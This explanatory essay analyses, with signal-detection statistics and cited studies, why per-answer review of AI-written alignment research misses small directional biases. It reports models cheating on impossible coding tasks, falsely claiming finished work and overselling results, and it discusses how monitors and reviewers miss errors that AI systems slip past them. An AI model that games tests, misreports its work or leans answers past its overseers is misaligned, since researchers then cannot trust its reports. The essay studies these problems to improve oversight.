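# Statistical power of per-answer review against small directional bias

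## What per-answer review is asked to catch

Per-answer review is a form of quality control in which a reviewer, human or AI, checks each answer without looking at the others and accepts it or flags it as unacceptable or suspect. It suits faults that are visible in a single answer, such as a wrong calculation or an invented citation. Directional bias, by contrast, is a consistent average shift of answers towards one side, and it can be present even when a reasonable reviewer would pass every answer. Whether review can expose such a bias depends on its statistical power, the probability that a test detects a bias of a given size when that bias is present.

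The question now matters in practice in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of this research consists of narrow questions. Which of two experiments should run first? If a model makes fewer false statements on an honesty test, has it become more honest, or has it learned to recognise the test? Is a small model's behaviour a good enough guide to a large one's? AI systems can answer thousands of such questions, and often a competent researcher could defend either answer.

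Accepted answers influence later work. A team that accepts a proxy builds its next experiments on it, and a team that reads an ambiguous result as reassuring moves on to another risk. A slight preference for the reassuring reading, repeated over thousands of answers, could bias a whole research programme.

### How much research AI systems now do

The developers' own figures show rapid growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, counted 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation. According to OpenAI's November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help but failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building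 AI surging* reports that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A model leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

On 10 November Anthropic went further, saying in a filing that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of capability progress, though it based this on what it expects from future models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Outside confirmation is partial. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that capability scores of Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted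 most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

People still make the large decisions. OpenAI said in September that its staff set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Agents already make some decisions, but mostly smaller ones within tasks that somebody else has chosen.

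### The argument that review misses systematic errors

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argue that these smaller decisions are enough to cause trouble. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set aside deliberate sabotage of research and consider AI agents that do not scheme, meaning they do not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. These agents help produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not scheming either. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could look convincing and still be badly wrong.

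Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, although people may still judge it well. For example, it is hard to write down what makes an image a picture of a bus, but anyone can check whether that label is right. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of the output is systematically flawed.

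Alignment research, on their account, contains many tasks of this last sort. Researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so they measure proxies and judge how relevant each one is to the real case. They must also combine findings whose uncertainties depend on one another, and decide which directions deserve more effort. Even work that looks clear-cut involves judgement calls. An agent doing automated red teaming (probing a model for bad behaviour) decides which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the result.

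Human researchers also make errors on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find, largely because training on human feedback optimises agents for approval. This training discourages the mistakes that human judges notice but not those they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for because no human colleague would make them. In the paper's example, an agent names the file for a scheming test scheming_test.py, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Eventually, some alignment solutions may rest on arguments that no human can follow.

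Volume makes this worse, because reviewers catch less when they must read many answers quickly. Human attention already seems scarce. Human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude generated more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review and, according to Mint, about 50 reach a human. That system looks for threatening behaviour, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much human review research answers would get.

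Correlated errors are the reason most relevant to whole sets of answers. Agents with the same weights (the numerical parameters of a model) and the same training data tend to err in the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not scheming. Together the papers would make a strong case if they were independent. But all ten might rely on the same unproven theory of how agents behave, in which case they could all be wrong at once, even though no paper's claims went beyond its own evidence. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time is unlikely to notice that the shared assumption puts the combined case at risk.

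In many sciences, later work corrects such errors. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory. Alignment researchers may not have time for later correction, because an over-optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Errors can also spread. Once agents propose their own metrics, a flaw in one metric affects all the research that optimises against it.

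Bowkis and colleagues argue from premises and do not measure a detection rate, so evidence on reviewers' accuracy has to come from other studies. The figures they cite measure how often models misbehave, not how often reviewers notice. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. The paper proposes an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them.

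"Systematic error" in the paper's sense also covers more than directional bias. An agent that always misapplies the same statistical method errs systematically, but the mistake may favour the reassuring conclusion in one study and the alarming one in the next. Optimisation for approval gives some reason to expect a lean in one direction, because judges probably prefer work that looks finished and successful, and the paper mentions agents that oversell incomplete work. Nobody can tell from the argument how large that lean would be.

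The argument is weaker where an objective score can settle the matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents search for training methods to mitigate ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief). They picked failures that public benchmarks can measure, so that they could judge fixes by score rather than rely on fallible human judgment. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents produced far more methods than people could check by rerunning them, so an AI monitor read each method's code and rejected the method if, for example, it used benchmark data for training.

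A lean arose in the set as a whole despite per-answer review with clear rules. When Chen and colleagues compared the agents with human researchers, the agents' figure was the best score from roughly 150 methods. As they point out, the best of many noisy scores is too high on average, because a method wins partly by luck. An inspector could find nothing wrong with any of the 150 evaluations, and the winning figure would still be inflated.

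### Random error, directional bias and power

Reviewers can't measure a lean if they can only accept or flag an answer. They can measure it by giving each answer a lean score, a number for how far it favours one side, with zero as neutral. On safety questions, a positive score might mean that the answer favours the reassuring reading. It is hard to decide which answers deserve a zero, because alignment questions seldom have known correct answers.

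If four answers score −1, −1, 1 and 1, their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Standard deviation measures spread and is the square root of the average squared distance from the average. Adding 0.1 to every score gives −0.9, −0.9, 1.1 and 1.1. The standard deviation is still 1 and no single score looks odd, but the average has risen by 0.1, which is the directional bias.

Random errors partly cancel when scores are added up, but a directional bias accumulates. If scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the random part of the total over *n* answers has a standard deviation of √*n*, while a bias of 0.1 per answer adds 0.1 × *n*. Over 100 answers, both equal 10. Over 10,000 answers, the standard deviation is 100 and the total bias is 1,000.

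It is usually easier to work with averages. The standard error is the standard deviation of an average, that is, how far the average would typically stray from its true value if one drew a fresh sample each time. For *n* independent scores with standard deviation σ,

standard error = σ / √*n*.

The standard error of the average score is σ/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 scores with σ = 1. This formula assumes that the scores are independent. If the same model wrote all the answers and its errors come in clusters, the true standard error is larger.

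Whether a shift in lean scores counts as large depends on how much the scores vary across answers. The standardised bias, *d*, is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A shift of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives *d* = 0.1, as does a shift of 1 with a standard deviation of 10.

A test also needs a rule for when to report a bias, and any such rule will sometimes be wrong. For the 400 scores discussed earlier, a test for positive bias only could report a bias whenever the average exceeds 0.082. If the answers are unbiased, the average will still exceed 0.082 about 5% of the time by chance. This probability of reporting a bias when there is none is the test's false-alarm rate. If the answers have a bias of 0.1, the average will exceed 0.082 about 64% of the time, so the test's power against that bias is about 64%. The test will miss the bias in the remaining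 36% of cases.

Raising the threshold to 0.116 would cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, but it would also reduce power to about 37%. A finding of no bias is hard to interpret without knowing the test's power.

### A programme of 3,000 answers

Suppose a research programme collects 3,000 answers from AI systems and gives each of 30 reviewers 100 different answers to score for lean. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0.1 towards one side, so *d* = 0.1. A pooled test, which combines the results of many reviews in one statistical test, could use all 3,000 scores. If the scores are independent and the reviewers all use the scale alike, the standard error of the average is about 0.018, less than a fifth of the 0.1 shift.

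Yes/no questions make a bias of this size easier to picture. Suppose the questions are near-even, so that unbiased answers would be "yes" half the time, and the AI systems answer "yes" 55% of the time. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, the shift is 0.05 and the standard deviation is very nearly 0.5, so *d* is again 0.1. Over 3,000 questions, the systems would give 1,650 "yes" answers, compared with about 1,500 in an unbiased set. The surplus of 150 is obvious from the count, but no reviewer could pick out which 150 "yes" answers were due to the bias.

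## What a single review can reveal

A reviewer who opens one of the programme's 3,000 answers sees a single lean score and must decide whether to flag it. Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse such a decision. It dates from the 1950s and, according to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, became the main model for experiments in which participants say whether a stimulus is present. Participants sometimes report a light when the screen is blank, because their sensations vary even when nothing is shown. The theory measures separately how well they can distinguish a light from a blank screen and how readily they say "yes".

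### The signal-detection model

In its simplest form, the model treats each lean score as the sum of two parts:

lean score = *b* + *e*.

Here *b* is the directional bias, which is the same for every answer, and *e* is ordinary variation, which differs between answers because the questions and data differ. Ordinary variation averages zero and, in the running example, has a standard deviation of 1. We also assume it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The reviewer flags an answer if its score exceeds a threshold *t*.

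Two probabilities describe how the reviewer performs. The hit rate is the probability of flagging an answer from a biased set. The false-alarm rate per answer is the probability of flagging an answer from an unbiased set. (The false-alarm rate of a test, by contrast, concerns the verdict on a whole set.)

The sensitivity index, written *d*′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the average biased score and the average unbiased score, divided by their common standard deviation. It can also be calculated from the two rates:

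*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate per answer),

where *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. For a reviewer who reads every lean score without error, *d*′ equals the standardised bias *d*, which is 0.1 in the running example. Reading errors lower it. If the reviewer's readings are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, *d*′ falls to 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. Several reviews of the same answer can win back some of this loss, but they can't raise *d*′ above 0.1.

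Lowering the threshold raises both rates and leaves *d*′ unchanged. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, observed such a shift in AI reviewers. They asked five language models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models could always see a customer review that exposed the fault. Some recommendations also came with an account of the checks the recommending assistant claimed to have made. In trials where the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, more elaborate accounts raised the share of sound recommendations that the models wrongly rejected from 39% to 60%. The models caught at least 99% of the faulty ones throughout, and *d*′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because nearly all the extra rejections were of sound recommendations. Chen, Zheng and colleagues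 calculate that the stricter behaviour would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm.

A high flag rate is therefore poor evidence of a good reviewer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models that discriminate equally well can have very different thresholds. The *d*′ values in the restaurant experiment are also more than twenty times the 0.1 in the running example, and they come from planted errors that the evidence plainly contradicted.

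### What one flag is worth

Suppose the reviewer sets the threshold at 2 standard deviations. In an unbiased set, 2.28% of answers score above it, which is the false-alarm rate per answer. If a bias raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations, an answer exceeds the threshold whenever its ordinary variation exceeds 1.9, so the hit rate is 2.87%.

How much should one flag change anyone's mind? By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that the set is biased by the ratio of these two rates:

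0.0287 / 0.0228 = 1.26.

Someone who gave the set an even chance of being biased should now put the probability at 56%. An accepted answer is weaker evidence still. It multiplies the odds of bias by 0.9713/0.9772, or 0.994, which lowers an even chance to 49.8%.

These figures assume that the reviewer flags only answers that lean too far in the bias's direction. Many reviewers would flag an extreme answer on either side and might not record which. The bias pushes more answers over the upper threshold but fewer below the lower one, so the total flag rate rises only from 4.55% to 4.66%, and a flag multiplies the odds of bias by 1.02. If the review form has no space for a flag's direction, most of the small amount of evidence the flag could provide is lost.

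### The limit for any reviewer

A more skilled reviewer might get more from a score than a fixed threshold allows, but there is a limit. Suppose an answer is equally likely to come from a biased or an unbiased set, and the reviewer knows exactly how often each score occurs in both. The reviewer must guess from that one answer which set it came from. The best strategy is to guess the set in which the observed score is more probable. The two bell curves cross halfway between their averages, at 0.05, so the reviewer should guess "biased" for scores above 0.05 and "unbiased" for scores below it.

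Let Φ(*x*) be the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If the set is biased, the score exceeds 0.05 with probability Φ(0.05). If the set is unbiased, the score falls below 0.05 with the same probability. Either way, the guess is right with probability

Φ(0.05) = 0.52.

A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

No other rule does better, including one that rests on intuition. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses the relevant inequality to analyse software that judges whether a student's essay is AI-written. Applied to review, it is

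hit rate − false-alarm rate per answer ≤ TV,

where TV is the total variation distance between the biased and unbiased distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. "The reviewer flags this answer" is itself an event, so its probability cannot differ between the two sets by more than TV. With even odds, the chance of a right guess is ½ + ½ (hit rate − false-alarm rate per answer), which is at most ½ (1 + TV). For two bell curves a distance *d* apart, TV = 2Φ(*d*/2) − 1. A bias of 0.1 gives a TV of 0.04, and the limit is again 52%.

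The limit on a reviewer's accuracy from one answer rises slowly with the size of the bias, from 69% for a bias of one standard deviation to 84% for two. For a reviewer to be right 95% of the time, the bias would have to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which is a large bias.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) stresses that the overlap between two distributions is a property of the observation, so a better classifier can approach the limit on accuracy but can't raise it. More informative observations can raise it, and the 52% figure assumes that the bias alters only the lean score. If a biased system also used a stock phrase that an unbiased one never used, the two systems' texts would overlap less than their lean scores do, and a reviewer might recognise the bias from one answer. Unlike the ideal reviewer, though, real reviewers usually don't know how often an unbiased system would give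 each answer to the question in front of them.

The limit also applies only to one answer at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that two sources become easier to tell apart as independent samples accumulate, even if the sources are close. In experiments on a related task in *Who's Your Judge?* (2025), human ratings became easier to tell from AI ratings with larger groups of ratings and finer rating scales.

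### Why a lower threshold does not help

A threshold of 2 catches so little that a reviewer might lower it. The table shows the effect of doing so when the bias is 0.1. The last column assumes that the reviewer guesses "biased" after a flag and "unbiased" otherwise, and that both are equally likely beforehand.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate per answer | Hit rate | A flag multiplies the odds by | Right guesses |
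|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.19% | 1.38 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 1.26 | 50.3% |
| 1 | 15.87% | 18.41% | 1.16 | 51.3% |
| 0.05 | 48.01% | 51.99% | 1.08 | 52.0% |
| −1 | 84.13% | 86.43% | 1.03 | 51.1% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 increases the share of correct guesses, because the reviewer then uses scores from the middle of the range, where most scores lie. But each flag becomes weaker evidence of bias. At 0.05, the best threshold, the reviewer flags 48% of unbiased answers and is right only 52% of the time. Below 0.05, accuracy falls and flags continue to weaken.

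Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would also create more work, since the expected number of flags in an unbiased set of 3,000 answers would rise from 68 to 476, and somebody would have to decide what to do about each one. Those decisions may not be reliable, given that the AI judges in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) agreed poorly on whether an extra flag marked a real minor issue or a spurious one.

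### Two meanings of "too small to flag"

People may call a bias too small to flag either because it rarely pushes an answer over the reviewer's threshold or because the reviewer's rule accepts every answer the bias could produce. More reviews help detect the bias only in the first case.

In one of the judgement calls that Bowkis and colleagues list, agents read red-teaming transcripts and rate how worrying the tested model's behaviour was. A reviewer might flag a rating only if it is much milder than the reviewer's own. If agents rated every transcript a little too mildly, their ratings would be flagged slightly more often. At the running example's rates, the expected number of flags in 3,000 answers would rise from 68 to 86.

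That difference carries information, although the lean scores themselves would carry much more. The accepted answers are also evidence, so the calculation has to include them along with the flags. Each of the 86 flags multiplies the odds by 1.26, and each of the 2,914 acceptances multiplies them by 0.994. If the answers are independent, the product of all 3,000 factors is about 9. A count of 68 flags would instead divide the odds by about 8.

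Suppose the agents recommend which of two experiments to run first, and the reviewer follows a tolerance rule, accepting any recommendation a competent researcher could defend. If both orders are defensible, an unbiased system might put the more reassuring experiment first half the time and a biased system 55% of the time, but the reviewer accepts every recommendation from either system. Because an acceptance is equally probable with and without the bias, it multiplies the odds that the system is biased by 1, so the odds stay the same however many recommendations the reviewer reads.

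In *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026), a language model read the same eight excerpts from a company filing in two roles. As an investor who only buys shares, it recommended buying and based its case mainly on the company's $15.4 billion of liquidity. As a short seller, who profits when a share price falls, it recommended selling and relied on a $5.6 billion contingent liability. Both figures were in the excerpts. A reviewer who checked only that the figures were real and the reasoning was defensible could have accepted both recommendations.

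In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran about 5,000 analyses in which AI agents tested the same hypothesis on the same dataset. They gave the agents different instructions and had an AI auditor judge the validity of each analysis separately. The auditor rejected 23% of analyses done under neutral instructions and 53% of those by agents told to search for supporting results. A single rejection would therefore multiply the odds that an agent had been told to search for supporting results, rather than given neutral instructions, by only 2.3. Over hundreds of analyses, though, the difference in rejection rates would be obvious.

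Milder instructions barely affected the rejection rate. The auditor rejected 21% of analyses from agents told that the hypothesis was probably false and 22% from agents told that it was probably true. With roughly 1,000 analyses in each group, a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. The two groups' conclusions differed only modestly, but a reviewer could hardly have told from the rejection counts which instruction the agents had received. The auditor was judging methods, and valid methods can support either conclusion. After Bertran and colleagues removed the rejected analyses, the conclusions still varied with the instructions, mainly because of the confirmation-seeking instructions.

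A low flag rate does not show which kind of rule the reviewers applied, and the boundary between the kinds is not sharp in practice. With a threshold of 5 standard deviations, a bias of 0.1 standard deviations raises the probability of a flag by about two-thirds, yet 3,000 answers would almost certainly produce no flags. A review's designer therefore needs to know how the flag rate responds to a shift in the answers. If it doesn't respond, reviewers must record something else, such as which defensible option each answer gives.

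### Detecting a bias without finding the affected answers

Suppose a pooled test has established that the set is biased. In the yes/no version of the running example, about 150 of the 1,650 "yes" answers are surplus. If the questions were all equally close, each "yes" has the same 1 in 11 chance of being surplus. Rereading the answer does not change that chance unless its text contains some other trace of the bias.

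Schnell notes that an observer can be certain whether a human or an AI wrote a text only if the other could never have produced it. Similarly, an unbiased system could have given either answer to a near-even question, so a reviewer cannot be certain from one answer that the system is biased.

Flags narrow the search only a little. Of the 86 expected flags in the biased set of 3,000, about 68 would have occurred without the bias, so roughly one flag in five is due to it. A much more accurate reviewer can have a similar problem when the affected answers are rare. In Schnell's example, a detector flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of those and 495 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are right.

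How the bias is spread also matters. An average shift of 0.1 could come from a shift of 0.1 in every answer, or from a shift of 2 in 5% of answers and none in the rest. The concentrated bias is no easier to detect from one randomly drawn answer. The best possible guess is right just under 52% of the time, because 19 answers in 20 are unaffected. Finding the slanted answers is easier, however. With a threshold of 2, the flag rate roughly doubles to 4.7% and slanted answers account for just over half of the flags, but half of the slanted answers still go unflagged.

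Someone who needs only the average of all the answers can subtract an estimate of the bias without knowing which answers it changed. That correction does not help with a decision that depended on one answer. If a team adopted a proxy because of a single "yes", it could not decide whether to keep the proxy just by knowing that bias produced 1 in 11 "yes" answers. It would need new evidence on that question.

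## How well human and AI reviewers notice slanted answers

Reviewer discrimination, written *J*, measures how well a reviewer tells slanted answers from fair ones. It is the share of slanted answers the reviewer marks as slanted, minus the share of fair answers marked the same way. A perfect reviewer has a *J* of 1, while one who flags at random or accepts everything has a *J* of 0. If slanted answers differ from fair ones by only 0.1 standard deviations of lean score, a reviewer judging each answer from its score alone can have a *J* of at most 0.04.

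Unlike *d*′, *J* depends on the reviewer's threshold. In the restaurant experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, *J* fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4 as the AI reviewers became stricter, although *d*′ changed little.

Few studies report both the share of planted errors that reviewers find and the share of sound passages they wrongly flag. Most report only the first, which sets an upper limit on *J*. A reviewer who finds 30% of errors has a *J* of at most 0.30, and less if the reviewer also flags sound passages. These limits are generous for slanted answers, because the planted errors are usually ones a careful reader could prove wrong, while a slanted answer may contain no provable error.

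### Peer reviewers and planted errors

One large experiment tested peer reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, by inserting nine major and five minor errors into papers sent out for review. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each of three papers and found, on average, 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors (29% to 33%), so *J* was at most 0.33.

The reviewers also differed widely in how many errors they found. For the paper with an average of 2.58, the standard deviation was 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally able and had found each error independently, it would have been about 1.4 at most. A group's average *J* is therefore a poor guide to any particular reviewer's.

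Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. The kinds of flaw differ, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the one for planted flaws.

### People who check an AI's answer

A reviewer normally reads the AI's answer before forming a view, which can make errors harder to notice. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers judge 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The freelancers gave an initial probability, saw GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received guidelines,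 written by the model, for checking its answer.

The model was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 74% without the guidelines and 73% with them, so they would have done about as well by accepting every answer.

These figures don't settle what *J* was. Let *h* be the share of wrong answers that participants overruled and *f* the share of right answers that they overruled. Then

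accuracy = 0.75 × (1 − *f*) + 0.25 × *h*.

Setting accuracy to 0.74 gives *h* = 3*f* − 0.04, so *J* = *h* − *f* = 2*f* − 0.04. If participants overruled 5% of right answers, they must have overruled 11% of wrong ones, and *J* would be 0.06. If they overruled 20% of right answers, *J* would be 0.36. Even then, they would not have improved on the model, because right answers were three times as common as wrong ones and overruling a right answer lowered accuracy as much as overruling a wrong one raised it.

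Participants' research moved them less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but on average they still became more confident in wrong answers. Some said they concluded that the model was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. That reasoning would be even less reliable for a slanted but defensible answer, which research may never contradict.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment with 192 people in which reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. None of these participants were specialists, and Recchia and colleagues note that experts might show less confirmation bias.

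Reviewers could also record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces was more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in 33% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed. The review should therefore compare the AI's answer with the reviewer's first answer, because a revised answer already contains some of the AI's bias.

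### Slanted text that readers call balanced

The experiments described so far tested errors, but researchers at Cornell University tested slant directly by giving people an AI writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side of a public issue. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reproduces the abstract of their *Science Advances* paper, which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some with slanted suggestions and some without. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking, weeks after the researchers had recorded their opinions.

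The suggestions moved people's opinions towards the AI's side, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

Three-quarters of the participants who received the slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. At most a quarter therefore recognised the slant, so *J* was at most 0.25. It would be lower if some participants would also have called fair suggestions biased. The slant was also blatant, with one suggestion stating that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution. However, the participants were writing essays, and people whose job is to look for slant might find more of it.

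In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. In contrast, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people acquired from an AI system's recommendations. In one of its experiments, some participants learned the system's error rate. A specific error rate may be easier to act on than a general caution, but the tasks also differed, so a designer shouldn't rely on a warning without testing it.

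The opinion shift matters for review because a reviewer whose views have moved towards the AI's side will judge slanted answers by those shifted views. Reviewers may be less susceptible than the Cornell participants, since the same arguments had a weaker effect as a static list than as live suggestions. It is unknown whether expertise protects them. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, argues that spotting a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's own view of a problem has changed. He adds that no study has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for such changes.

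### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers' results vary far more than those of the *BMJ* reviewers. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review machine-learning conference submissions, 55 of which contained a total of 145 planted errors. A few of these errors resembled slant, such as changing a statement that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to say that it "consistently surpasses all prior methods". But a reviewer could prove the new claim wrong, because the paper's results still contradicted it.

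*ProReviewer* (2026) compared the reviewing system of that name with others on 115 papers, each with one planted error. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 paper-error pairs, with each error undermining a main claim. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* covers 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, at three levels from subtle to blatant. None of these experiments gives an exact *J*, so the table shows upper limits.

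| Experiment | AI reviewer | Upper limit on *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Two open-weight models, ordinary instructions | 0.12 |
| Alharbi | The same models, told to cross-check claims | 0.22 |
| *ProReviewer* | ProReviewer and three other systems | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| *FLAWS* | GPT-5, with ten guesses per paper | 0.39 |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 0.61 |
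| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 0.81 |

The choice of model affects detection most. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three leading models with the same prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. Detailed instructions also helped some models. They raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's share from 12% to 37% on the astrophysics papers, but barely changed GPT-5.5's. Almost every system found a larger share of the more severe errors, which is direct evidence that a detection rate measured on blatant errors overstates performance on subtle ones.

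Citation errors are the closest thing to slant in this benchmark, because they misstate what the evidence shows. They range from subtle, such as misquoting a published value by one standard error, to blatant, such as reversing the cited paper's conclusion. On the astrophysics papers, a system that the same research team built to always retrieve and read the cited papers found 47% of these errors. No other system found more than 27%. On the machine-learning papers, several models did better than that system, apparently because they already knew the literature. A reviewer who can't see the evidence will struggle to tell whether an answer overstates it.

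In some failures, ProReviewer identified an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. A form that requires a lean score for every answer would keep such information.

*J* also depends on the share of sound passages that these systems flag, and that figure is missing. Most of the systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had false-positive rates below 10%, but those rates are the share of a reviewer's flags that were wrong. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 could point to ten passages to find one planted error, so it might flag nine other passages each time it succeeded. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which covers 100 planted errors in ten papers, warns that AI reviewers also report illogical or fake errors but does not count them.

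The rejection rates in the experiment by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu allow *J* to be calculated for slanted analyses, if analyses produced under neutral instructions count as fair. Their AI auditor had a *J* of 0.30 against agents told to search for supporting results. Against agents told only that the hypothesis was probably true, its *J* was −0.01, with a standard error of about 0.02, so the true value was probably below 0.03. The auditor was checking validity rather than slant, but the milder instruction is closer to slight directional bias than any planted error is.

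### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Many automated reviews check answers in one long conversation to save money, so the model can see its earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether this affects the model's judgement. It gave 12 models 63 items that required a yes/no judgement, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split.

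Over 84,088 calls, the history of earlier exchanges moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. It changed the model's usual verdict in 15% of comparisons. Five exchanges had about as much effect as fifty, and the effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model was already uncertain. The model is likely to be uncertain on questions that a competent researcher could answer either way.

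The direction of the shift is less clear than its existence. Temkit concludes that earlier exchanges push models towards "no", even when the earlier answers were balanced. But the signs of his results do not match his definition of the bias score, and in a follow-up with two models, "yes" became more likely after both kinds of one-sided history. About 7% of the responses gave no clear verdict, which in the worst case would reduce the overall effect from 0.17 standard deviations to about 0.03.

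A shift of five percentage points is as large as the bias in the yes/no version of the running example, so a reviewer's history could create or hide a bias of the size the review is meant to detect. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each item or, if that is too expensive, a mix of items likely to receive "yes" and items likely to receive "no". Verdicts from separate contexts can still be combined afterwards for a pooled test.

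### Blind spots that the answerer and reviewer share

Reviewers judge slant relative to what they consider neutral. A reviewer who shares the answerer's preference sees a slanted answer as fair and a fair one as slanted the other way.

Suppose slanted answers lean by 1 towards either the reassuring or the alarming side, and fair answers lean by 0. The reviewer estimates each answer's lean with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, and flags any answer that seems more than 2 from neutral. The table shows what happens as the reviewer's idea of neutral moves towards the reassuring side.

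| Reviewer's neutral point | Reassuring answers flagged | Fair answers flagged | Alarming answers flagged | *J*, reassuring slant | *J*, alarming slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0% | 4.6% | 16.0% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 30.9% | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 4.6% | 16.0% | 50.0% | −0.11 | 0.34 |

When the reviewer shares half of the slant, reassuring and fair answers are equally far from the reviewer's neutral point, so *J* is zero for the reassuring slant. When the reviewer shares all of it, the reviewer flags fair answers more often than reassuring ones. But a test that mixed the two slants equally and reported one average would give a *J* of 0.11 or 0.12 in every row, so it could not show that the reviewer was useless against the bias the answers actually had.

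Recording the direction of each flag helps somewhat. Counting only flags for a reassuring lean keeps *J* for the reassuring slant positive, but it still falls from 0.14 to 0.02 as the neutral point moves from 0 to 1.

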